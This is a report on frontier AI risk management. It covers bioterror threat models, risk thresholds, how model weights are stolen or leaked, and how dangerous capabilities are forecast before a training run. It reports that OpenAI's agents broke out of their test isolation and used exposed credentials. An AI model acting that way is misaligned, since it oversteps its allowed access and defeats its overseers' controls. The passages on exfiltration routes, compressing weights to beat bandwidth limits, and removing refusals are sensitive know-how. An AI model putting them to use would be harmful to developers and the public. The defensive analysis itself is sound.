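Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, modelled epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups. The model has six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could carry out the rest of the plan, the share who would try in a given year, the likelihood that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill. The main scenario assumes that AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps plan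 the attack.

Without safeguards, such an AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 14,000 estimate is about 1,200 to 305,000. The number of people able to carry out an attack would rise elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are in groups that are less likely to try.

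Righetti also changed the guesses one at a time. If 10% of these graduates could make the virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million of them also tried each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year. As in the worked case, the result depends heavily on whether a model that makes attacks easier also leads more people to attempt them.

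Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. In their median estimates, the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Their agreement with Righetti's estimates is weaker support than independent agreement would be, because they had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which may have influenced their answers. On several quantities, some of their individual ranges did not overlap.

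### Using numbers this uncertain

A sceptic could say that a range from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths is useless, or that it makes guesswork look like measurement. This view has considerable support in biology. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported experts' concerns that uncertain data and the role of hands-on laboratory knowledge make it hard to quantify how much AI helps. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical limit for biological risk and concluded that the evidence was too limited. Righetti notes that two earlier analysts of nuclear terrorism used similar models and reached very different conclusions.

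One reply is that a developer has to decide whether to train or release the model anyway. Without an explicit estimate, its decision still implies an acceptable level of risk, but outsiders cannot see what that level is. Written estimates also show where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may find that one expects three attempts a year and the other thirty, and they can then look for evidence on that point. Murray and colleagues add that numbers, unlike vague words, can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the model should be revised.

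These replies justify making the estimates, but a developer cannot rely on the estimates to show that a model is safe. Suppose the invented developer will tolerate 5 added deaths a year. A central estimate of 4 would not show that the model is within that limit when plausible guesses range from 1.25 to 500. The calculation is more useful for comparing safeguards or finding the guess that most needs better evidence.

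Some limits do not depend on an estimate of harm. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model from before 2026 in their comparison had done so, but in 2026 GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues chose this limit because it marks a clear change in ability, and it would still hold if their dollar estimates were wrong.

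### Turning a tolerable risk into limits

SaferAI's broader framework, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), connects estimates like these to decisions. It adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and has four parts. In risk identification, the developer reviews known dangers from the literature, runs an open-ended search for unknown ones, and builds threat models of the most serious. In risk analysis and evaluation, the developer decides how much risk is tolerable and turns that into measurable limits. In risk treatment, it puts safeguards in place and checks that they work. Risk governance settles who makes the decisions and who checks them.

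The tolerable level of risk should ideally combine a probability and a severity over a period of time. US aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the level through a democratic process, and that developers should publish their own until then.

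The developer cannot measure deaths that have not happened, so it needs indicators. A capability indicator, which the paper calls a key risk indicator, could be a score on a test of hacking or laboratory skill. A safeguard indicator, or key control indicator, measures how well the protections work, for example by tracking how often users get past a filter. The developer decides in advance what standard the safeguards must meet if the model reaches a given score. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench requires the third of five levels of protection against theft, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

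Once the developer has fixed the tolerable risk and the capability level, the threat model determines the minimum standard for the safeguards. In the worked case, the model adds 20 deaths a year without safeguards and the developer tolerates 5, so the safeguards must prevent at least 75% of the added harm:

1 − 5/20 = 0.75

Without safeguards, a later model that raised the attackers' success rate to 2.5% instead of 1.5% would add 40 deaths. The required share would then be 87.5%. If the 5 deaths also cover cyberattacks and loss of control, the developer has to divide them among its threat models, which makes each limit stricter.

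Campos and colleagues say that developers must stop development if the safeguards cannot reach the required standard. To make developers more likely to do this, they want a named senior manager to be responsible for each risk. A chief risk officer, who does not make the risk decisions, would advise and challenge these managers, the board would oversee them, and independent auditors would check the process. They also recommend a risk register, a regularly updated list of each risk with its owner, indicators and residual risk.

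### How much depends on context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection, that risk depends more on context than on the model. For instance, a request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice could come from a supplier or a fraudster, and the model may have no way to tell which. If the danger depends mostly on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves, a limit on the model's test score doesn't address the main causes.

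This criticism is fair for a limit based only on test scores, but a threat model already includes much of the context. In the worked case, the number of groups, their success rate without the AI model and the deaths per attack all describe the world outside the AI model. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the expected harm by a factor for how outsiders get access. They roughly estimate that a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability would add less than $1 billion of harm a year only if attackers' effective access fell to about 1.5% of what a public service would give them. The same model could therefore be acceptable for use inside the company but not for public release.

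Some of the most effective protections may be outside the developer's control, such as screening by sellers of synthetic DNA. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They lowered their estimate to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

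But context can change after the assessment, for example if somebody steals the weights. The SaferAI researchers assumed in their cyber scenarios that attackers had full access to a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that relies on a favourable context also has to estimate how likely it is to last.

### Why most of the work comes before the final training run

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work while they are still planning the model and running small experiments. A developer doesn't need the finished model to write its threat models, set the tolerable risk and choose the paired limits. It can then use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, to predict which limits the new model will cross. The main tasks left for later are measuring what the model can do and looking for dangers that nobody foresaw.

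They give two reasons for starting early. Some safeguards, particularly strong protection of the model weights, take a long time to put in place. Commercial pressure is also lower during planning than just before a release, when a delay costs more and the company has an incentive to lower its standards.

The plan depends on predictions that may be wrong, as the survey forecasts for the virology test were. If the hypothetical developer expects its model to cross a limit in the fourth month of training but it does so in the second, safeguards scheduled for the fourth month will be two months late. A cautious developer would have safeguards ready before training starts, beginning with those that protect the weights.

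## Estimating the risk that weights are stolen or leaked

A developer estimating this risk has to ask who would try to take the weights, how likely they are to succeed and what they could do with a copy. Headlines about stolen AI cover several kinds of events, only some of which involve someone else obtaining the weights.

### Five kinds of loss

Weights are stolen when somebody copies them without permission and keeps them for private use, and publicly leaked when somebody posts them where anyone can download them. In the best-known leak, in March 2023, copies of Meta's language model LLaMA spread online soon after Meta began sharing the weights with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model whose performance approached GPT-4's. The US research organisation RAND cited both leaks in *Securing AI Model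 Weights* (2024), and counted at least one and possibly two irreversible leaks of a leading model.

Neither leak seems to have required a break-in at the developer itself, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider hacking into a frontier developer and copying its weights. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that this has never happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

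People can also use a model without permission while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A handful of people from a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed where the model was hosted, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group was still using the model regularly two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web. Most of these details come from a single Bloomberg report. Because the intruders never hold the weights,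 a developer can end this kind of access by closing accounts.

Training methods are harder to guard than weights because they do not sit in one file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes them as scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A rival that learns them still has to pay for its own training run, but the developer may never discover the leak.

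In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee described this as a common way to produce training data. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax, and the agencies listed the models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a similar accusation by the White House in April. Outsiders cannot easily check how much distillation contributed to the Chinese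 models, and the accusations come from one side of a commercial and political rivalry.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities, but not its weights, by training another model on a very large number of its answers. The weights can be stolen or leaked as soon as the first checkpoint is saved, but the risk of distillation mostly begins when the developer opens its service to customers, because before then only staff, testers and partners can collect the answers.

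### Who might take the weights, and how

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With their help, RAND divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

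| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Regular software updates, multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or attacking without a specific target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
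| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

No level guarantees security. RAND defined the first four by what they can "likely" stop, and a level 5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks at that level. The top two levels differ as much in the priority a state gives an attack as in the skill behind it. A leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but it gives only a handful its full attention.

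RAND also listed 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing the defences entirely. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The other four are eavesdropping and other unusual ways into data or networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing a spy among job applicants. Most of these routes have precedents in attacks on other kinds of organisation. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

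Several of the routes RAND lists appeared in the events of 2026. The Mythos group got in through a supplier. OpenAI's agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. RAND also lists forgotten copies, and OpenAI found a checkpoint still in use six days after it thought it had locked away the whole family of models.

The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only level 1 security. RAND then assigned each security measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically use the route the measure blocks. Eight routes were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones.

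An assessor can use the catalogue as a checklist, because strength against one category does not make up for a gap in another. Good encryption does little against a bribed employee who has permission to read the weights. RAND did not include insiders among the threats that level 2 addresses, and called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

The ratings date from 2024 and are probably too low today for the weaker attackers, because AI can now supply much of the skill they lacked. One attack route RAND lists is exploiting a software flaw that is publicly known but not yet fully fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from an AI research organisation, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is open-weight,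 meaning that its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, has published the weights for anyone to download. A developer that uses RAND's classes should therefore consider what a criminal group can do with current AI models.

### The top level, and where developers stand

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Level 5 would require storing the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the model is serving customers. Nobody could be alone with the equipment, and even authorised staff could not take large amounts of data out of the room. The developer would have to make its own software and hardware or get them from an extremely reliable source. Some of these changes would take years.

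The exception for serving customers creates a problem, because a commercial model has to be online. RAND did not think that standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A model that only staff use has less reason to be online, so isolation should be easier before release than after it, though it would still slow researchers' work.

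RAND's experts disagreed about how much of this is worthwhile. Some thought that level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. An assessor who reports that a developer has reached level 4 is therefore applying a standard whose contents the experts dispute.

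There is little public information about how well developers protect their weights. In its 2026 report on training methods, RAND wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels of its security scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, including early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The standard it adopted was not meant to stop a state that specifically targets the company. That standard is closer to RAND's level 3 than to its level 4, although the measures in the standard and the scale do not correspond exactly.

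A list of measures also shows only what a developer has installed, not whether the measures work. OpenAI had tested the isolation around its cyberattack tests, but its agents later got past it. At level 3, RAND recommends that an elite outside team try to break in, with access to the system's design and code. At level 4, the developer should also stage attempts to steal the weights. An assessor can ask when someone last ran such a test, how far the testers got, and how long the security team took to notice them.

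### How long it takes to copy a model

The invented developer's model fills a 2-terabyte file. Real models are of similar size: Amazon's open-weight Ergo, with 1.1 trillion weights, would take up 2.2 terabytes at two bytes each. A thief who has reached the file still has to get it out. Two terabytes is 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the copying time is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

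at 1 gigabit a second: 16 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

at 10 megabits a second: 16 trillion ÷ 10 million = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days

A thief could copy the file overnight at one gigabit a second but would need more than two weeks at 10 megabits a second, which gives the security team that long to notice. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's alarm came eleven days after the agents' activity began. With the same delay, a thief limited to 10 megabits a second would have copied about 59% of the file and would not yet have a working model.

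RAND recorded a heated debate among experts about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The argument for limits is that text takes up little space. Ten megabits a second is enough for roughly 200,000 English words a second, so a limit that slows a thief down badly could still let a model answer thousands of customers at once. Images and video need far more capacity, as does research, where staff routinely move checkpoints and large datasets between computers. A thief can hide among this research traffic.

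A limit also has to cover every way out. If ten servers each have their own 10-megabit connection and the thief can use all of them, copying the weights takes less than two days. Someone who walks out with a storage drive avoids the limit. Thieves can also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, with some loss of quality. The leaked Mistral model was compressed this way. At half a byte per weight, the invented model would take up 0.5 terabytes and could be copied over the slow connection in 4.6 days. The developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest useful version of the model and on how quickly its own staff have detected intruders in tests.

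### Putting a number on theft

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each month that somebody steals the invented developer's weights. This figure and those that follow from it are illustrative. The chance of at least one theft in *n* months is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

This gives a 3% chance of theft or leak over the six months before release and 11% over two years. If the developer cancels the release but keeps the file for another three years, the weights are exposed for 42 months in total and the chance rises to 19%. Deleting every copy at the end of the sixth month would keep the chance at 3%.

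The formula assumes a constant rate, which is unrealistic. Few people know about a model during training, and many more want it once the developer has announced what it can do. The number of copies and of staff with access also tends to grow. If the monthly chance is 0.2% during the four months of training, 0.5% during the two months of internal use and 2% after release, the risk before release is 1.8%, but the two-year risk is 32%. Better defences could lower the rate over time.

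The formula also treats the months as independent, but an intruder who gets in during the second month may still be there in the sixth, waiting for the finished model. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A developer that finds signs of an old break-in should raise its estimate for every month since.

Nobody has measured the monthly rate of weight theft, and the public record does little to narrow it down. Five leading developers over three years would have a combined 180 months of exposure. If each had a 0.5% chance of theft per month, there would be a 41% chance of no thefts in that time. Even at 1.7% per month, the chance of no thefts would be almost 5%. Some thefts may also have gone unreported, since state attacks rarely become public.

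The developer therefore has to rely on expert judgement, and it can learn more by asking the experts about each type of attacker separately. They might estimate the monthly chance of theft at 0.3% for states, 0.15% for insiders and 0.05% for criminals, for a total of 0.5%. Halving the insider risk would then reduce the two-year chance of theft from 11.3% to 9.7%. Eliminating the criminal risk would reduce it less, though it might be much cheaper. These comparisons are more reliable than the total, because an error that inflates all three estimates equally leaves their order unchanged.

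### What a thief can do with the weights

Most of the protection around a released model does not carry over to a stolen copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, filters and the power to ban users all depend on controlling access to the model. The paper is about models whose developers publish the weights, but a developer can't control access to a stolen copy either.

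Stolen or leaked weights still include the effects of refusal training, because that training changes the weights. But anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, and AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse this way. Altering the model may not be necessary. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. An assessment of theft therefore has to start from what the model can do without its safeguards, which means testing a version with them removed.

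A thief also needs to know how the parts of the network fit together. RAND expected this to be harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might be able to work it out from the file's structure. The thief also needs enough computing power to run the model. If a specialised chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, the 2-terabyte model needs at least 11 of them, or three if the thief compresses it to 0.5 terabytes. The model is therefore too large for an ordinary laptop, but a criminal group that can rent chips could run it.

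Running a model at a small scale is also cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack would cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at their developers' advertised prices. But computing power limits how many agents a thief can run at once, so a small group could run a few, while a state with its own data centres could run thousands.

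The possibility of theft changes the standard that safeguards have to meet. In the worked case of chemical and biological attacks, the safeguards had to prevent 75% of the added harm, reducing it from 20 expected deaths a year to the tolerated 5. That calculation took it for granted that the developer would keep control of the weights. Suppose instead that after two years there is an 11.3% chance that the weights are freely available without safeguards. The expected number of added deaths in the following year is then

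0.887 × 5 + 0.113 × 20 = 6.7

which exceeds the limit. To get back to 5, the safeguards on the developer's own service would have to prevent about 85% of the added harm. The alternative is to protect the weights better.

This calculation treats every theft as a public leak. But a state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, because sharing it would help the state's rivals and reveal the break-in. If the state did keep it secret, small groups planning a chemical attack would not get the model, and the added deaths in that threat model would stay at 5. The harm would come from the state's own actions, such as running more cyberattacks or studying the stolen model to improve its own models. The developer might not learn of the theft for years, so nobody would know to prepare for this harm.

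A public leak gives the model to far more people than a secret theft does, including those who are hardest to deter. But it becomes known quickly, and defenders can study the same copy. The developer cannot recall the model in either case, and a secret copy can become public later if someone steals it from the thief. When experts estimate the chance of theft, the developer should therefore ask which outcome they mean, and match each outcome to the threat models it affects.

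### Whether theft matters when open-weight models are close behind

An attacker may not need to steal a model's weights if a free model will soon be just as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For cyberattacks, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

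Other measurements of hacking ability point to a similar gap. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap had "broadly held" by December. That month, Kimi, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks.

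The objection is partly right, because a free model of equal ability reduces the marginal risk from theft. Suppose an open-weight model with no effective safeguards catches up with the invented developer's model six months after that model is released. If the weights leak at the end of the fourth month, two months before release, attackers gain eight months of access. At 20 deaths a year, that comes to about 13 expected deaths in total, because after the eight months attackers could have used the free model instead. A theft a year after release would add almost no expected deaths in this threat model. The harm from a theft therefore shrinks over time, even though the chance of theft keeps growing for as long as the file exists.

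Eight months can still matter a great deal. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the defenders who received Mythos Preview in April found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before attackers had a comparable model. They regard GLM-5.3, which arrived about five months later, as such a model, and in simulated tests they bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but their timing is close to Lee and Barry's. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the defenders would have lost most of those five months.

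The published estimates also understate the lead a thief could gain. Raschka compared open-weight models with publicly available closed models, and noted that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The most valuable target is often a model that the developer has not yet released or never will release. OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face, would not have appeared in any of these comparisons.

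An average lag can also hide large differences between abilities. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden improvement in hacking seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi has since matched a June model on some of AISI's tests, but neither model completed the hardest ones. AISI also cautioned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, so a developer worried about biological weapons would need a separate comparison of skill in biology.

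The lag also isn't fixed. If the US agencies are right that distillation is central to how Chinese developers keep up, American companies could lengthen the lag by blocking it. According to MeriTalk, the agencies recommended better detection of suspicious accounts and subtle changes to the answers those accounts receive. A thief with the weights would avoid both measures and could generate as much training data as its chips allowed. Stolen weights could therefore shorten the lag, so the lag may not make stealing them pointless.

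The objection is often sound for an old model. Once an open-weight model matches it in every dangerous ability that worries the developer, a thief gains little from the old weights. The developer can then focus on protecting its newest checkpoints, including those of models it doesn't plan to release.

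## Deciding whether to start a training run

Before starting a training run, a developer has to compare a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and how soon, with the schedule for when the security and other safeguards for such a model will be working. If the model could become dangerous before its safeguards are ready, the plan is cheapest to change before training begins.

### The procedure

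The developer first writes down the planned compute, data, and training methods, the reinforcement learning that will follow pretraining, and the tools the model will be able to use. For each threat model, it then forecasts how the finished model would score on the tests tied to the relevant capability thresholds. The forecast should describe the model without safeguards, because that is what a thief would have. It should also be a range rather than a single figure, to show how far off it could be.

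If the whole forecast range is below the thresholds, the developer can start the run and check the forecast against the first checkpoints. If a realistic part of the range is above a threshold, the developer has to estimate when a checkpoint could first reach that threshold. The protections that the threshold requires must be working by that date, which may be months before the planned release.

The developer then has five choices. It can proceed as planned if the protections will be ready in time. It can shrink the run so that the forecast falls below the threshold. It can change the data or the methods, for example by leaving out material on dangerous pathogens, and repeat the forecast. It can delay the start until the protections are ready. It can also abandon the run, which makes sense when it knows of no protections that would bring the residual risk within its limit. Whichever it chooses,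 it should record its assumptions and name the checkpoint results that would make it reconsider.

### Forecasting loss from compute

In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. For each piece, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. If the model gave that piece a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39; at 50%, it is 0.69. The developer averages this loss over a large amount of text. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for loss.

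Loss tends to fall smoothly as compute grows, and a scaling law is a formula for that curve:

loss = floor + *b* × compute^(−*a*)

The floor is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is never fully predictable. The developer estimates the floor, *a* and *b* by training several small models and fitting the curve to their results. For example, suppose the floor is 1.50 and models trained with 1, 4 and 16 units of compute have losses of 2.50, 2.40 and 2.31. Their losses above the floor are 1.00, 0.90 and 0.81, so each fourfold increase in compute reduces the loss above the floor by a tenth. At 64 units, the predicted loss is 0.73 above the floor, or 2.23 in total.

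In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the article includes the company's loss curve. But a fall in loss from 2.31 to 2.23 has no obvious meaning for someone worried about cyberattacks, so the developer still has to work out how loss, or the compute behind it, relates to the model's ability to do dangerous tasks.

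### Forecasting scores on dangerous tasks

In this invented example, a developer tests its models on 100 hacking tasks and has set its threshold at 60%. Its three most recent models used 1, 4 and 16 units of effective compute and solved 5%, 12% and 27% of the tasks. The planned run will use 64 units, four times as much as the last one.

Forecasters often convert each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed, because a straight line through the percentages would fit badly and would pass 100% if extended far enough. The latest model solved 27% of tasks, so its log-odds are ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1.0. Any log-odds value converts back to a score between 0% and 100%.

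| Effective compute | Log-odds | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 4 | −2.0 | 12% |
| 16 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 64 (forecast) | 0 | 50% |
| 128 (forecast) | 0.5 | 62% |

The log-odds rise by about one with every fourfold increase in compute. Another fourfold increase would bring them to 0, which is a score of 50%. An exact fit gives 49%.

The 64 units already include the better algorithms the developer has tested. Its researchers are also working on methods that might double effective compute again, to 128 units. Doubling is half of a fourfold step, so the log-odds would rise to 0.5 and the forecast to about 62%. The model exceeds the threshold if the new methods work, but not otherwise.

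Averaging the two forecasts would be a mistake. If the methods have a 40% chance of working, there is a 40% chance that the model crosses the threshold, and the developer has to decide whether it can accept that. The average forecast of about 55% would hide this risk because it looks safe.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated how fast methods improve by training small models with the public datasets and model designs of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and better model designs a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, that is about 44-fold in six years, or a doubling every 13 months. A developer whose last run was a year ago should therefore treat a doubling from better methods as ordinary. Patel and Han worked at a tiny fraction of frontier scale and tested fairly easy skills,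 so the rate for a frontier developer could be quite different.

A developer can also easily check its forecasting method against its earlier models. Using only the first two scores, the hypothetical developer would have predicted 26% for its third model, which scored 27%. That is encouraging, but it is only one success over a fourfold step, and a developer that relies on very small models has to extrapolate much further.

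The scores are also imprecise. With 100 tasks, luck could easily have changed the smallest model's score by two tasks and the largest model's by four. If they had solved 3 and 31 tasks instead of 5 and 27, the forecast for 64 units would be 64%. If they had solved 7 and 23, it would be 37%. A larger set of tasks would narrow this range, and writing more tasks costs very little compared with a frontier training run.

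### Working out when the protections are due

If the new methods work and effective compute accumulates evenly over the four months of training, at 32 units a month, the line reaches 60% at about 112 units, three and a half months into the run. The model may reach 60% a little later than that, because a checkpoint from the middle of a run is often weaker than a finished model that used the same compute.

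The developer's stronger security will take nine months to build, and work began three months before the planned start of training. It will be ready six months after that planned start, about two and a half months after the first dangerous checkpoint. Delaying the run by that long would have the security ready in time. Halving the run also works in this case, because 32 units that count as 64 give a forecast of 50%. If the new methods then fail, however, the developer will have a model that solves about 38% of the tasks, while the full run would have produced one that solves 50%.

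Shrinking the run guarantees a less capable model to avoid a danger that may not arise, while delaying it preserves the capability but leaves the chips without their main workload. The developer could also start on time and promise to pause at three months if the security is late. This is reasonable if the forecast date for the security is reliable, but if the date slips, the developer would have to stop a run on which it had already spent most of the money.

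### Meta's reference class

A developer can also compare a planned model with existing ones. According to version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026), the company sets out each planned frontier model's expected abilities, deployment plans, types of input and output, intended uses and expected compute. It then compares these with those of its own and other companies' models to identify a "reference class" of similar models.

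Meta uses the class to anticipate the new model's risks, choose which assessments it needs and judge which safeguards might suit it. During development, Meta compares the model's performance with what it expected from the class and uses the results to decide when to run further tests. For example, a certain level of coding ability would typically lead Meta to test the model for cybersecurity risks.

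The method doesn't need a curve, and it uses experience that a curve leaves out, such as how people have misused similar models and which safeguards they got past. It is most useful to a developer that is catching up with others. A developer building the most capable model in the world can find models of similar size or design, but none that show what happens at the new level of ability. Choosing which models to compare also takes judgement, and a developer in a hurry could pick ones that turned out to be harmless. An outside reviewer can ask which models the developer left out and why.

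Meta's conditions for continuing to develop a model depend on the risk level that two senior managers assign after tests of a version without safeguards. If continued development could itself contribute substantially to a catastrophe, Meta commits to continue only after it has put safeguards in place and checked that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also promises to then protect the model's weights as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", but the commercial condition allows weaker security than the threat calls for.

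### How forecasts fail

Some abilities appear abruptly. The simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues used as a limit has 32 steps, and an attacker must complete them all. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each one 90% of the time completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, this rises to 19%, and at 98% to 52%. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the result. If the developer's earlier models all scored zero on the whole attack, it has no trend to extrapolate. It can predict better by scoring each step separately, though this will miss any step that nobody thought to test.

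Gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining are a bigger problem for forecasts based on loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A forecast based only on o3's pretraining loss would have put its capabilities at about GPT-4o's level.

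Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning, giving models more compute per question, and training them to reason in writing before answering. These changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch's four measures, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the size of the gain depends on what the developer trains for, and a developer that plans to add many hacking-like tasks to its reinforcement learning should expect a forecast based on its past hacking trend to be too low.

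Suppose new reinforcement learning and tools are worth as much to the invented developer's model as a fourfold increase in compute. The forecast for 64 units rises from 50% to 73%, so the model crosses the threshold even if the other new methods fail. At 32 units of effective compute a month, the run now produces a checkpoint within the first month that could reach 60% with the later training. A capable thief could add that training, so the security may have to be ready almost as soon as the run begins.

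Progress in pretraining can also speed up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster extending the old trend from February to November would have expected a fall of about 0.017. The new rate gives 0.117, a fall that would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

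The cause of the acceleration is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that most of it is OpenAI catching up. gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know it is true. If gw is right, the fast rate may not last, but a developer about to scale up after a long gap should expect a larger jump than its trend predicts.

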